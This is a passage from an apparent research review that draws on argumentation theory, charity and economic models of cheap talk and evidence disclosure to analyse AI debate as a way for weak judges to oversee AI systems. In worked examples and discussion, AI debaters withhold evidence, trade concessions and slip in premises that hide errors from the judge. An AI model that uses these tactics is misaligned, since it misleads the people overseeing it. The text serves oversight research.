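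Walton (1993) similarly writes in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that when people debate, each debater's real goal is to persuade an audience or referee, and that arguments can do that without being very rational. He and Krabbe classify debate as a mixture of persuasion and quarrelling, though Walton thinks a good debate should come close to a critical discussion.

A debater who makes a claim and then can't defend it looks weak to an audience, so a challenge can succeed even if the debater admits nothing. With no third party, a participant who never admits defeat can't be made to lose. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, concludes that the persuasion model has no place for a judge and proposes a separate type, adjudication dialogue, in which the two sides argue their cases and then the judge decides. Adversarial AI debate fits this type best. Li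 and colleagues describe a debate protocol in nearly the same way, as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments.

Prakken's judge is far from weak, though. In his example, a plaintiff claims 500 euros under a contract, and the defendant replies that he was insane when he agreed to it. The judge rules on who must prove what and excludes a laboratory report that arrived too late. The plaintiff then says that he could not have known about the insanity because the defendant looked normal. The judge rejects the claim because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, a point the defendant had not raised.

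In a critical discussion, the participants decide together what they both accept, who has to prove what and whether the defence succeeded. Feteris explains that nobody can expect the parties to a lawsuit to cooperate like this, so the judge does it for them. The judge also acts as an extra antagonist, checking whether the law supports the plaintiff's claim even if the defendant doesn't turn up.

A weak judge is poorly suited to this work, so adversarial protocols settle much of it by rule or leave it to the opponent. For example, the sensitivity rule in Li and colleagues' protocol means the judge doesn't have to decide how much fragility is acceptable. Cooperative formats leave more of the work to the debaters, which helps only if they do it honestly.

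A debate with assigned sides is still a persuasion dialogue, because the theory concerns commitments, which depend on what participants say and accept in the dialogue and not on what they privately believe. Beliefs may still affect how well they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study, measured models' opinions on subjective questions before having them debate, and reported that they were more persuasive when defending positions that matched those opinions.

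Jiang and colleagues' Disagreement Resolution, a cooperative format, is more like a critical discussion, in which the losing side withdraws, than an inquiry, which starts with an open question. Oddly, it is closer to the ideal of a persuasion dialogue than the adversarial format is.

The judge could also join the conversation. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, propose inquiry dialogues between people and AI systems. In one of their examples, an assistant offers a user a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user picks Miami because of a report about labour practices in Dubai, and the assistant can consider this preference in future. The user may know less than the assistant about hotels and flights but knows more about their own values.

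Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want such a dialogue to establish exactly the claims that follow from the participants' combined information. This requires participants to be honest and to say everything relevant that the rules allow. They consider both assumptions reasonable because the participants share a goal. That may be true for a team of doctors, but in the oversight of AI systems, honesty is one of the things in doubt. Combining information also cannot correct a false belief that every participant holds, and two copies of the same model are likely to share many false beliefs.

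### One dispute, argued twice

Suppose twenty people in a small town fall ill, and the question is whether the town's well was the cause. Alice says it was, and Bob blames a canteen. The judge is the mayor, who has no training in medicine or statistics.

Alice knows that 18 of the 20 drank from the well, but also that nine in ten people in the town drink from it. Bob knows that 15 of the 20 ate at the canteen, although only a quarter of the town eats there. He also knows that a laboratory found nothing harmful in the leftover food.

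If they are trying to persuade the mayor, Alice mentions the 18 cases and leaves out how many other people drink the same water. Bob may find the missing figure and reply that 18 out of 20 is what anyone would expect from a harmless well. Alice can concede the figure and still defend her answer, perhaps by arguing that heavy rain washed dirt into the water. She can also retract her original argument. Walton says that persuasion dialogue has to allow this, because participants should give up something they accepted if it turns out to be false. But the mayor may see a retraction as a sign of weakness, so Alice has a reason to change the subject instead. Bob then presents his 15 cases without mentioning the laboratory test, and the mayor won't hear about it unless Alice already knows of it.

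In an inquiry, Bob volunteers the laboratory test. Alice gives both figures and points out herself that they are no evidence against the well. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say inquiry should let participants attack their own arguments, which persuasion dialogues don't allow. Alice and Bob can also build an argument neither could make alone. For example, if Alice has a map of the streets the well supplies and Bob has the patients' addresses, they can check whether the illness follows the pipes. They may end by saying the evidence is insufficient, an answer neither was defending before the mayor.

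Strict inquiry allows less retraction than persuasion does. Walton calls the ideal inquiry cumulative, meaning that once the participants accept a statement, it stays accepted until the end. They therefore need strong evidence before accepting anything. Alice and Bob would not record that the canteen was the source until they had explained why the food samples were clean. Walton adds that inquiries with uncertain evidence need a looser rule, and language models surely need one too, since they often have to correct themselves.

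Letting debaters retract claims freely also helps liars, as it did in the 2018 digit experiment. Krabbe (1999) notes that people generally dislike it when someone goes back on a commitment, and in a debate they have this practical reason to dislike it. A cooperative format has to let debaters correct their mistakes without letting them escape every objection by changing their claims.

The mayor's task also changes. After the contest she has to choose between two incomplete cases, whereas the inquiry gives her one conclusion with reasons, much as an expert adviser would. If Alice and Bob have fallen into an agreement trap, in which debaters converge on the same wrong answer, their account may contain no sign of the error.

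### Sliding from one type into another

Conversations often change type partway through, sometimes for good reasons. In an example that Walton and Macagno discuss, a builder and a homeowner are negotiating how deep a house's foundations should be. The builder says he gave way on steel girders for the roof, so it is the owner's turn to give way on the foundations. Instead of bargaining, the owner asks what the official standards are and how deep the foundations of nearby buildings go. They pause the negotiation to look for this information, then resume it better informed. Walton and Krabbe call this an embedding, because the new dialogue serves the goal of the old one.

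A shift is illicit when it obstructs that goal, and often one side makes it without the other's agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob, now supposedly inquiring together, start to behave like the builder. Alice accepts Bob's doubtful figure for the canteen, and in return he accepts hers for the well. They appear to be cooperating, but they are bargaining over facts. Walton points out that someone who makes a concession in a negotiation sacrifices something to get something back, and doesn't thereby assert that anything is true. Unless the mayor can check the figures, she may not be able to tell an honest concession from a trade.

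Persuasion can also turn into quarrelling. Walton's example comes from the Canadian parliament in 1989, when John Turner, the leader of the opposition, asked why the finance minister did not apply a new sales tax to the lies the minister's party had told at the last election. Though phrased as a question, this added nothing to the discussion of the tax, as most people would notice. Quarrelling can be harder to spot in an AI debate, as with Bob's quibbles over ambiguous wording in the mathematics experiment. An ambiguity matters if it changes the answer, and a judge who can't do the mathematics may not know whether it does.

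A debate can also slide from persuasion into expert advice. A speaker who asks "Do you think you know more about this than Doctor X?" invites the listener to defer instead of weighing arguments. A debater that writes like a textbook may have the same effect without mentioning an expert, which could partly explain why manipulations such as the added jargon in Liu and colleagues' experiment can work.

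Van Eemeren and Houtlosser doubt that the idea of a shift between types of dialogue adds anything. They argue that if a threat is out of place in a persuasion dialogue, it should be enough to say so. They have a point about judging a single move, but the idea of a shift helps explain why people miss bad moves. Walton, whom they quote, says the move would be correct in the new type of dialogue and so has "a surface appearance of correctness" to an uncritical observer.

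To catch an illicit shift, a judge has to remember the dialogue's purpose and check whether the latest turn still serves it. A judge whose only disadvantage is not having read a hidden story can often do this from the transcript. One who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to tell a clarification from a quibble, and one who is too easily impressed by expertise will reward the debater for the shift. In an adversarial debate, the opponent gains by pointing out the shift. When two cooperating debaters start trading concessions, both may benefit from keeping quiet, and the judge has to notice the shift without help.

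## Is arguing adversarial by nature, and what does charity require?

Someone who gives reasons for a claim seems to take a side against anyone who doubts it. Some philosophers conclude that opposition is part of all arguing, whatever type of dialogue people think they are having. Others think it is a habit that arguers could drop. The dispute grew out of complaints about harsh treatment in philosophy seminars and became a question about how much opposition good reasoning needs. A common remedy for too much opposition is charity, which means reading other people's arguments generously.

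### The adversary method in philosophy

In *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (first published in 1983), Moulton (2003) criticised what she called the Adversary Paradigm, the view that the best or only way to evaluate a philosophical claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. Philosophers who accept this view write for an imagined opponent, look for counterexamples to other people's general claims and defend their own against the same treatment. They admit that a critic may overlook a flaw, but they think any gentler test would give the claim an unfair advantage.

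Moulton has little objection to this as one method among several, but she objects to philosophers treating it as the standard for all reasoning. People's beliefs come in systems, while a debater challenges one claim at a time and has to accept many of the opponent's other beliefs to get started. The loser can keep the conclusion and look for another argument, or blame their own performance. Vague proposals do suspiciously well because their supporters can dismiss every counterexample as a detail to work out later. The method also draws attention to extreme positions, so moral philosophers end up addressing egoists and theorists of knowledge end up addressing sceptics, possibly at the expense of more interesting views.

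Moulton's main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Thomson grants her opponents' premise that a fetus is a person, then asks readers to imagine waking up to find that music lovers have plugged them into a violinist with a kidney disease. The violinist will die unless they stay attached for nine months. If they may unplug themselves, then abortion is not wrong just because the fetus is a person. Moulton calls the paper excellent and thinks no argument could work better against an adversary, but it leaves open whether abortion is wrong for some other reason. Someone deciding whether to have an abortion may also think about duties to family and friends, or about the life the child would have. A counterexample has to leave most of this out, since an analogy with every relevant feature would just be another case of the same problem.

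Moulton still accepts that opponents can use counterexamples to show that an argument fails, but she denies that counterexamples can supply a better answer or the reasons for one.

She also disputes the common reading of Socrates as the model adversary. His method of questioning, the elenchus, used premises that the other person accepted and succeeded only if it convinced that person, not just an audience.

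### An argument for minimal opposition

Govier (1998), in *Argument, Adversariality, And Controversy*, asks whether arguers could get rid of opposition altogether. She calls a practice adversarial if its participants have opposing roles, as prosecutors and defence lawyers do. Such roles often come with rudeness, name-calling and a failure to listen, which she calls ancillary adversariality. The opposition that remains without them is minimal adversariality.

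She repeated her case for it in a 1999 book, *The Philosophy of Argument*. Suppose Ann thinks the last bus leaves at eleven and Ben thinks it leaves at ten. With X standing for Ann's claim, the argument goes like this:

1. Ann holds X.
2. She therefore thinks X is correct.
3. She therefore thinks not-X is incorrect.
4. She therefore thinks anyone who holds not-X is mistaken.
5. If she argues for X, she is arguing against not-X.
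6. People who hold not-X are therefore her opponents where X is concerned.

Govier herself put question marks beside the last two steps of the argument. The argument doesn't require hostility, and the opponent may even be imaginary. For example, someone wondering whether to travel to Africa helps herself by acting as her own opponent and raising objections to her reasons for going.

Rooney (2010), in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason*, thinks the first mistake is in step 4. Ann can think that Ben's belief is mistaken without thinking that Ben is wrong, but arguers easily move from judging the belief to judging the person. Rooney also questions the word "against" in step 5. Ann is considering Ben's evidence, so she could just as well say that she is arguing with him, as people converse with one another. Calling him an opponent, as step 6 does, makes it easy to conclude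 that if Ben persuades Ann, he has won and she has lost. But Ann is the one who gains, because she has replaced a false belief with a true one and will catch her bus, while Ben has learned nothing.

Hundleby (2013), in *Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries*, objects to the opening steps as an account of how people think, even though they look like harmless logic. People believe many things without noticing that they do, so Ann may never stop to judge her belief correct. She is even less likely to go through the opposites of her beliefs and judge each one incorrect, which takes leisure and often some training in logic.

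Hundleby adds that people can disagree without contradicting each other. One person says it is cold outside, another says it is beautiful, and both may be right. People also give reasons when nobody disagrees. A teacher who explains why water expands when it freezes persuades a pupil that the ice-cube tray may overflow. A physicist who builds equipment for a chemistry experiment may have to convince a chemist who had no view about it that it will work.

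In response, Govier (2021) concedes in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality* that her model was flawed and that critics could question even its earlier steps. She now starts from what it is to give an argument. Someone who offers premises is trying to support a conclusion and has to answer any objections to the premises or the reasoning, because otherwise the support fails. Arguing therefore always has an oppositional element, even if nobody present disagrees.

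This argument is better than the six steps, but it proves less than the word "adversarial" suggests. The physicist may have to answer a doubt about whether the equipment is accurate enough, but that doubt could come from a colleague who badly wants the experiment to succeed. Arguing well requires someone to look for objections and someone to answer them, but they can want the same outcome, and they may be the same person.

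Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, attributes the opposition to how reasons affect a listener. People can't directly choose what to believe, so an argument may change their minds whether they like it or not, and the new belief may be unpleasant or affect how they act. He concludes that argument can be adversarial even between people who agree. By this standard, Ben becomes Ann's adversary when he shows her the timetable. Casey may be right that reasons always put some pressure on a listener, but if every argument does this, the pressure can't help anyone choose between ways of arguing.

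Govier and Hundleby also disagree about how to reduce hostility. Govier recommended politeness, but Hundleby replies that standards of politeness differ for men and women, so people may hear the same objection as acceptable from a man and harsh from a woman. She sees more promise in formal rules of order, which are more specific and override the informal ones. Govier accepts the criticism of politeness, though she doubts that rudeness would serve women any better.

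### Opponents who share an aim

Aikin's *Fallacy Theory, the Negativity Problem, and Minimal Dialectical Adversariality* revises minimal adversariality so that it no longer depends on people having opposed roles. People argue for claims that someone doubts or might doubt, so somebody has to make the critical moves that test those claims. In earlier work, Aikin defended comparisons of argument with war and sport. Competitors in a sport cooperate by playing the same game under the same rules, and he thinks arguers can too. Govier reports that Aikin even considers arguing a pacifist activity, since people who argue are settling a dispute with words instead of weapons.

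The word "adversarial" has been doing several jobs in this dispute. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, separate them:

| Form | What it means | Does arguing need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Arguing to win | No, although it is very common |
| Stance | Taking a role opposed to someone else's | Not by definition, but people reason better when someone does |
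| Function | Raising objections and criticisms | Perhaps not by definition, but people need it to argue well |
| Effect | Changing beliefs in ways the listener does not control | Yes, by definition |

The physicist's colleague performs the function without having the attitude. A defence lawyer who privately hopes justice will be done takes the stance, also without having the attitude. Someone who does have the attitude may stay civil while keeping damaging evidence out of the discussion.

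Stevens and Cohen think people need opposition because of my-side bias, the tendency to notice evidence for conclusions they already favour. People are better at recognising a good objection from someone else than at thinking of it themselves. They also reason harder when they expect a particular person to look for their mistakes. But an opponent who is too eager to win may confuse or intimidate them. Stevens and Cohen's ideal is an "angelic devil's advocate", a sparring partner who takes the opposing role to help the arguer do well. They doubt that any real person can reliably do this. Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, also question the common assumption that devil's advocacy is good in itself, noting its bad reputation outside universities.

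Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby think arguers should not take opposed roles. They say the purpose of arguing is to improve what the participants know and understand, so everyone should share every task, including looking for objections to their own view. In *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*, Stevens and Cohen (2018) accept that purpose for the sake of argument but deny that it always requires cooperative behaviour.

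One of their examples is a couple arguing on a cold, wet night about whose turn it is to walk the dog. One remembers that her partner chased a raccoon away from the rubbish the night before, which weakens her own case. A fully cooperative arguer would mention the raccoon and probably end up walking the dog. That might be the fair result, but most tired people aren't willing to be that cooperative.

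Criminal trials offer a better reason for taking sides. Suppose a defence lawyer decides that her client is guilty and starts arguing for the prosecution. She may be trying to help the court find the truth, but the court was relying on her to present the defence, and nobody else will. So someone who cares about the truth can have good reason to argue for one side when the practice depends on each side making its case.

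Adversarial argument can fail if one side is too weak. Stevens and Cohen mention a case in which only one party could afford an expert witness. The American judge Richard Posner looked up the effects of a drug himself to correct the imbalance, which set off a dispute about how far a judge should intervene.

Mathematical proof is a clearer example of opponents with a joint aim. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes a proof as a dialogue between a Prover and a Skeptic. The Skeptic accepts the premises for the sake of argument, and the Prover then tries to reach the conclusion one step at a time. The Skeptic asks why a step follows if it is unclear, and looks for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The two oppose each other over individual steps, but both want a proof that is correct and that a reader can follow. The Skeptic helps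 only by objecting to steps that are unclear or wrong and accepting the rest.

A counterexample that the philosopher Imre Lakatos discussed shows how an objection can help the person whose claim it refutes. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and corners minus edges plus faces gives 2. Pyramids also give 2. Suppose the Prover claims that every solid with flat faces gives 2. The Skeptic replies with a square picture frame that has diagonal joints at its corners. The frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. The Prover notices the hole in the middle and restricts the claim to solids that would swell into a ball if they were made of rubber and inflated.

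Counterexamples can be constructive, contrary to part of Moulton's complaint, because the picture frame pointed to the missing condition. But someone still had to look for that condition, and a Skeptic who only wanted to defeat the original claim could have stopped after presenting the frame.

Dutilh Novaes defines adversaries as people whose interests conflict, so that each pursues something at the other's expense. The Prover and the Skeptic may disagree about a step without being adversaries in this sense. Two scientists racing to publish the same discovery are adversaries even though they agree. On this account, arguing isn't adversarial by nature. When interests do conflict, the conflict often exists before the argument starts, and demanding cooperative manners may only hide it.

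### What charity asks for

People who disagree can still read each other fairly, and the principle of charity requires them to. But "charity" can refer to several different requirements. Suppose Maya writes to her colleagues, "Nobody came to the Friday meetings last year, so let's move them to Monday." In fact, five or six of the thirty staff usually came.

Interpreting someone charitably means choosing the most reasonable meaning that their words and situation allow. For example, a charitable reader takes "nobody" to mean "hardly anybody". The logician Michael Scriven, whom Rooney quotes, asks for "the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation" and rules out unfair attacks, nitpicking and straw men. The main reason for charity is accuracy, since people speak loosely and expect listeners to fill in what they leave out. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and held that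 nobody could understand a stranger's words without assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs were true.

Accuracy also limits how charitable a reader should be. If Maya has misread the attendance sheet and really thinks that nobody came, the charitable reading is wrong, and a reader who adopts it will miss her mistake.

A stronger demand, often called steelmanning, is to improve an argument before criticising it. Maya has given no reason to prefer Monday, so a colleague might add on her behalf that most of the staff are free then. This helps if the aim is to decide when to meet, because pointing out the missing reason wouldn't show that Monday is a bad choice. Moulton similarly suggests asking which plausible premises would make an argument a good one.

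Repairs like this can make any argument logically valid, since a reader can always add the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". An added premise therefore has to be plausible in its own right. It also has to be one Maya would accept, because otherwise her colleague is attributing a new argument to her. The rule of critical discussion that an attack must address the other side's actual standpoint suggests a similar rule for arguments, which would forbid improving them as well as distorting them. Charity can also protect the vague proposals that Moulton complained about, if readers keep filling in details that the proposals' supporters never worked out.

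Charity may also be a moral duty to the speaker. In a passage Hundleby quotes, Govier says that offering people arguments can show respect for them as thinking beings who can change their beliefs for good reasons. Attacking Maya's "nobody" would not show her that respect. The duty seems to matter most when listeners tend to underrate the speaker. Hundleby describes discussions in which people ignore a woman's suggestion until a man repeats it, and listeners who treat a woman's claim to authority as a request for it.

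This duty requires people to take Maya's proposal seriously, but not to agree with it or rescue it. Doing her reasoning for her might even be disrespectful. Stevens and Cohen report a similar worry that uninvited persuasion can deprive people of the chance to think a question through for themselves. A duty to the speaker can also conflict with duties to others. If an engineer gives a bad argument that a bridge is safe, sparing the engineer's feelings matters less than protecting the people who drive across it.

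### Charity in front of a weak judge

A charitable reply in a private argument mainly affects the two people arguing, but in an AI debate it can also leave the judge better or worse informed.

Suppose a head teacher asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, whether replacing the school's gas boiler with a £20,000 heat pump will save money over ten years. Alice says it will, and Bob says it won't. The head teacher is a weak judge because she can't assess heating systems, but she can read a bill and multiply. Each year the school uses 120,000 units of gas at 10 pence each, which costs £12,000. Electricity costs 30 pence a unit. For simplicity, assume the boiler turns all its gas into useful heat.

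Alice argues that the pump produces four units of heat from each unit of electricity. The school would need 30,000 units of electricity a year, costing £9,000, and would save £3,000 a year, or £30,000 over ten years. But in one place she writes "£3,000 a month".

Bob could attack this mistake, since a saving of £36,000 a year on a £12,000 bill is absurd. The head teacher might decide that Alice is incompetent and rule for Bob, but the same attack would work even if the pump did save money. Instead, Bob says that Alice obviously means £3,000 a year, as her ten-year total confirms, and that they really disagree about whether the pump will produce four units of heat per unit of electricity. The manufacturer's data sheet gives four for underfloor heating and three for old radiators like the school's. At three, the pump needs 40,000 units of electricity, costs £12,000 a year to run and saves nothing.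 Bob has given up an easy point to direct the head teacher to the question that decides the dispute, which she can check against the data sheet.

Now suppose Alice argues instead that the pump will use a third as much energy as the boiler, so the heating bill will fall to a third. Her premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because each unit of electricity costs three times as much as a unit of gas.

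Bob assumes that Alice can't have overlooked something so simple. He says she must be relying on a night-time electricity rate of 15 pence. The pump would then cost £6,000 a year to run and would pay for itself in less than four years. He objects only that the cheap rate might not last for ten years. The head teacher thinks it will probably last for four, so she rules for Alice and buys the pump. But the school needs its heat during the day, when the cheap rate doesn't apply. Alice never mentioned that rate and Bob never checked it, but the head teacher assumed they both accepted it.

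When Bob corrected "a month" to "a year", he chose between two readings of Alice's words, and her figures showed which was right. But when he introduced the night-time rate, he added a premise that hid her error. Alice might have told him in private that she hadn't meant that, but in front of a judge she has a reason to keep quiet if she wants to win. Even if she only wants the right answer, she may find Bob's version more convincing than her own. If Bob gained only by winning, he would be tempted to attack the slip about months, but he would have no reason to rescue the argument about energy.

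Bob could have been generous without hiding anything. He could have answered the argument as Alice gave it, by multiplying 40,000 units by 30 pence, and then added that her argument might still work if the school could use a cheap night-time rate. The head teacher could have checked the multiplication herself, and she would have known that the cheap rate was Bob's suggestion and still needed checking.

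## When do advocates with opposed interests reveal the truth?

The head teacher choosing a boiler could check Bob's objection against a data sheet. Without one, she would have had only his word against Alice's. Economists have studied both situations since the early 1980s, using models in which speakers who want a particular outcome try to influence a decision-maker. In these models, opposed interests help the decision-maker learn the truth a great deal when speakers can prove what they say and very little when they can't.

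### When nobody can check what the speakers say

Cheap talk is communication that the listener can't check and that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse it with one speaker who knows the facts and one listener who makes a decision that affects them both. Suppose a builder knows what a repair will cost, while the client knows only that any figure from £0 to £1,000 is equally likely. The client wants to budget exactly what the repair will cost, but the builder wants the budget to be £100 higher than that.

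The client can't trust an exact figure, because the builder would add £100 to it, but a vaguer claim can be credible. Suppose the builder says only whether the cost is below or above £300. The client then budgets for the middle of the range, which is £150 or £650. If the cost is exactly £300, the builder would like a budget of £400, which is equally far from both. If the cost is lower, the builder prefers the small budget, and if it is higher, the large one, so he has no reason to lie. A builder who wanted only £50 extra could credibly name one of three ranges, but one who wanted £250 or more could not credibly say anything about the cost. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, the speaker always names a range like this, and that the listener can learn more when their preferences are closer.

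When the client learns nothing, economists call the outcome a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a babbling equilibrium, the speakers' words have no connection with the facts, and the listener ignores them.

Adding a second speaker with the opposite interest doesn't necessarily help the listener learn the truth. Suppose a ferry captain has to choose between a north and a south channel, and a sandbank blocks one of them. Based on past seasons, the captain thinks there is a 70% chance that the north channel is clear. Two pilots, Alice and Bob, know which channel is clear. Alice earns £100 if the ferry goes north and Bob earns £100 if it goes south, whatever happens to the ferry. Alice says the north is clear and Bob says the south is clear, and both would say the same if the sandbank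 were in the other channel. The captain therefore learns nothing from them and should keep the same estimate. The captain goes north and is right 70% of the time, as often as without the pilots. Neither pilot can gain by saying something else, because the captain ignores them both.

The captain can't solve this with a better rule for whom to believe, such as trusting whichever pilot gives more detail. Under any such rule, the pilots play the same zero-sum game wherever the sandbank is, because their possible statements and prizes don't change. If both play as well as possible, Alice's chance of winning is the same whether the north is blocked or clear, and so is the chance that the ferry goes north. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a babbling equilibrium to argue that competition between AI debaters does not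 by itself guarantee the judge anything.

The captain would do better with advisers whose preferences depended at least partly on the facts. Lu (2017) studies cheap talk with several speakers and concludes that a listener should consult people with small, opposite biases, although even they won't reveal everything. The client could ask the builder, who wants the budget £50 too high, and an accountant who wants it £50 too low. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) summarises a related result from Krishna and Morgan (2001), that a second expert helps only if the two experts have opposed preferences. The builder and the accountant both want a bigger budget for a more expensive repair, however, whereas the pilots want the same thing whatever the facts are. A debater who has committed to an answer and is rewarded only for winning is in the same position as the pilots.

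### When speakers can hide evidence but not forge it

Other models assume that speakers can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this assumption and cheap talk as two extremes, with many real situations in between.

Suppose a surveyor has rated a house for damp on a scale from 1 (very damp) to 5 (dry), and the seller has the report. A sceptical buyer can learn the rating without anyone else's help by treating silence as a 1, because a seller whose house scored 2 or more will then show the report. This works only if the buyer knows the report exists and which results the seller would want to hide. A more trusting buyer assumes a house is average, a 3, unless someone shows otherwise. The seller will show this buyer a 4 or a 5 and keep quiet about a 1 or a 2.

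Suppose a neighbour also has the report and wants the sale to fall through. The neighbour will show the buyer the report if the rating is 1 or 2, and the seller will show it if the rating is 4 or 5. If neither shows it, the rating is 3, as the buyer assumed. A buyer who started by assuming 2 would also end up with the right rating. Any rating that would change the buyer's mind helps either the seller or the neighbour, so one of them will reveal it.

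Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, work out when competition of this kind leads to good decisions. A single party may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want and what evidence might exist. Otherwise, competition generally doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it can make up for the decision-maker's lack of knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to serve those interests.

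Competitors can share an interest in hiding a fact. If the neighbour were selling a house in the same street, the two sellers would compete for the buyer, but both would hide a map showing that the whole street floods. This is an argument for zero-sum rewards in AI debate, because one debater then gains by revealing any fact that would change the verdict. Under a mixed-sum reward, both debaters may prefer to hide the same fact.

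The example also assumes that the neighbour has the report, that the buyer can understand it, and that someone has time to present the evidence. The time to present evidence is the limit that matters in Kovařík and Carey's model of feature debate.

The judge doesn't have to check much, though. In feature debate, Kovařík and Carey let the judge look up only one fact per debate. One is enough, because the opponent can point to the statement that needs checking. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, find that speakers need surprisingly little ability to prove their claims when the decision-maker knows the speakers have conflicting preferences.

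Advocates with opposed interests can reveal the truth when each is able to disprove the other's false claims. If a customer says a parcel never came, the customer can't prove it, but the courier would have a signature if the parcel had been delivered. The judge can therefore believe the customer unless the courier produces the signature. The complexity-theory protocols also depend on the opponent being able to expose a false claim.

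### Paying people to look for evidence

Someone has to find evidence before anyone can disclose it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how an employer should pay people to search for evidence when it can't observe their effort. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) present a version of Dewatripont and Tirole's model in which the employer can base pay only on the decision that follows the search.

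Suppose a town council can raise its bus fare, cut it or leave it alone. There might be good evidence for a rise, for a cut, for both or for neither. Looking for either kind takes an investigator effort worth £100 and succeeds half the time. If the council sees evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it leaves the fare alone.

The council could hire one investigator and pay £480 if the fare changes. An investigator who looks only for reasons to raise the fare will find them half the time, earning £240 on average for £100 of effort. Looking on both sides takes £200 of effort but also earns £240 on average, because the investigator will find evidence on exactly one side half the time. So the investigator looks on one side only. If the council instead paid for an unchanged fare, the investigator could earn the money by doing nothing. In this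 example, no payment based on the decision will get one person to do both searches.

If the council hires two advocates and pays each £480 when the fare moves in their direction, both will search. Each is paid only when they find evidence and the other doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so each earns £120 on average for £100 of effort. An advocate's evidence can cancel only the other advocate's work, whereas a single investigator who finds evidence on both sides cancels their own. The advocates have opposed interests, but the game is not zero-sum because neither earns anything if the fare stays the same.

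*Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) tested the idea in an experiment. When two tasks conflicted, participants put effort into both tasks significantly less often if one person was responsible for both than if different people were responsible for each. This supports the theory's claim about effort, but it doesn't show that two advocates lead to better decisions.

Beniers and colleagues add that advocates may give up too early. If one advocate finds good evidence for a higher fare in the first week, the other can at best keep the fare unchanged, for which the council pays nothing. The council could start paying for an unchanged fare, but then it would sometimes pay advocates who had done no work. A cheaper solution is to let one advocate search first and then set the other's payment based on what the first found, but the decision then takes longer or rests on less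 research.

An advocate with less to gain may not search for evidence at all. Gössl and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to merge with a competitor, opposed by a regulator whose staff gain little personally if they block the deal. If three kinds of analysis are possible, the company may do all three and the regulator none, so the judge hears only from the company. Allowing only two kinds can make it worthwhile for the regulator to compete. The judge can then never have all the evidence, but the decision may still improve because the evidence is more balanced. Money causes a similar problem in criminal trials. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because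 a defendant's wealth limits how much investigation the defence can afford.

### What silence can prove

In an adversarial procedure, the two parties make their cases to an arbitrator, while in an inquisitorial procedure the arbitrator investigates alone. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) proves that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither party proves its case.

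Suppose a contractor and a homeowner disagree about whether a job was finished, and each is equally likely to be right. If the contractor is right, he has proof 90% of the time, because he keeps good records. If the homeowner is right, she has proof only 30% of the time. When neither produces proof, the homeowner is probably right, since proof is missing 70% of the time when she is right and only 10% of the time when he is. The arbitrator should therefore place the burden of proof on the contractor. The arbitrator will then be wrong only when the contractor is right but has no proof, which happens in 5% of all such disputes.

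An arbitrator who investigated alone and found proof 60% of the time, whoever was right, would have to guess in the other 40% of cases and would get half of those wrong, for an error rate of 20%. The parties would do no better if each had proof 60% of the time. In this simple case, the whole advantage comes from one party being better informed and the arbitrator knowing which one. A weak judge may not know this, and if the arbitrator wrongly placed the burden of proof on the homeowner, the error rate would be 35%.

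*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) reaches a less favourable conclusion. In its model, each party presents its most favourable piece of evidence and the court compares the two, whereas a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no bias, and neither procedure is always more accurate. For example, if a landlord and a tenant each have the same flat valued several times, the midpoint between the highest and lowest valuations may be close to the truth, but it will probably be too high if the landlord pays for twenty valuations and the tenant for two.

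### Rules for a very short debate

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask how a judge should interpret a debate that is too short to cover all the evidence. In one example, two people disagree about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, and the better channel is the one that wins on most days. Both debaters have read all five reports. They can't lie, and can mention only days that favour their own channel. The judge has time to hear about two days.

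The judge could hear from Alice alone and let her win if she can name any two days that favoured her. She would then win wrongly whenever exactly two days favoured her, which happens in ten of the 32 possible combinations of reports. A stricter rule, which requires the two days to be both from Monday to Wednesday or to be Thursday and Friday, reduces the mistakes to four.

The number can fall to three if Alice names one day and Bob then replies with another. For each day Alice might name, the judge specifies in advance one or two days that count as an answer. Under one such rule, if Alice names Monday, Bob can win only by naming Tuesday. If he can't, the judge knows that both days favour Alice, although she has named only one. Alice can choose her own day but not the days Bob may use, so she can't win just by finding one good report.

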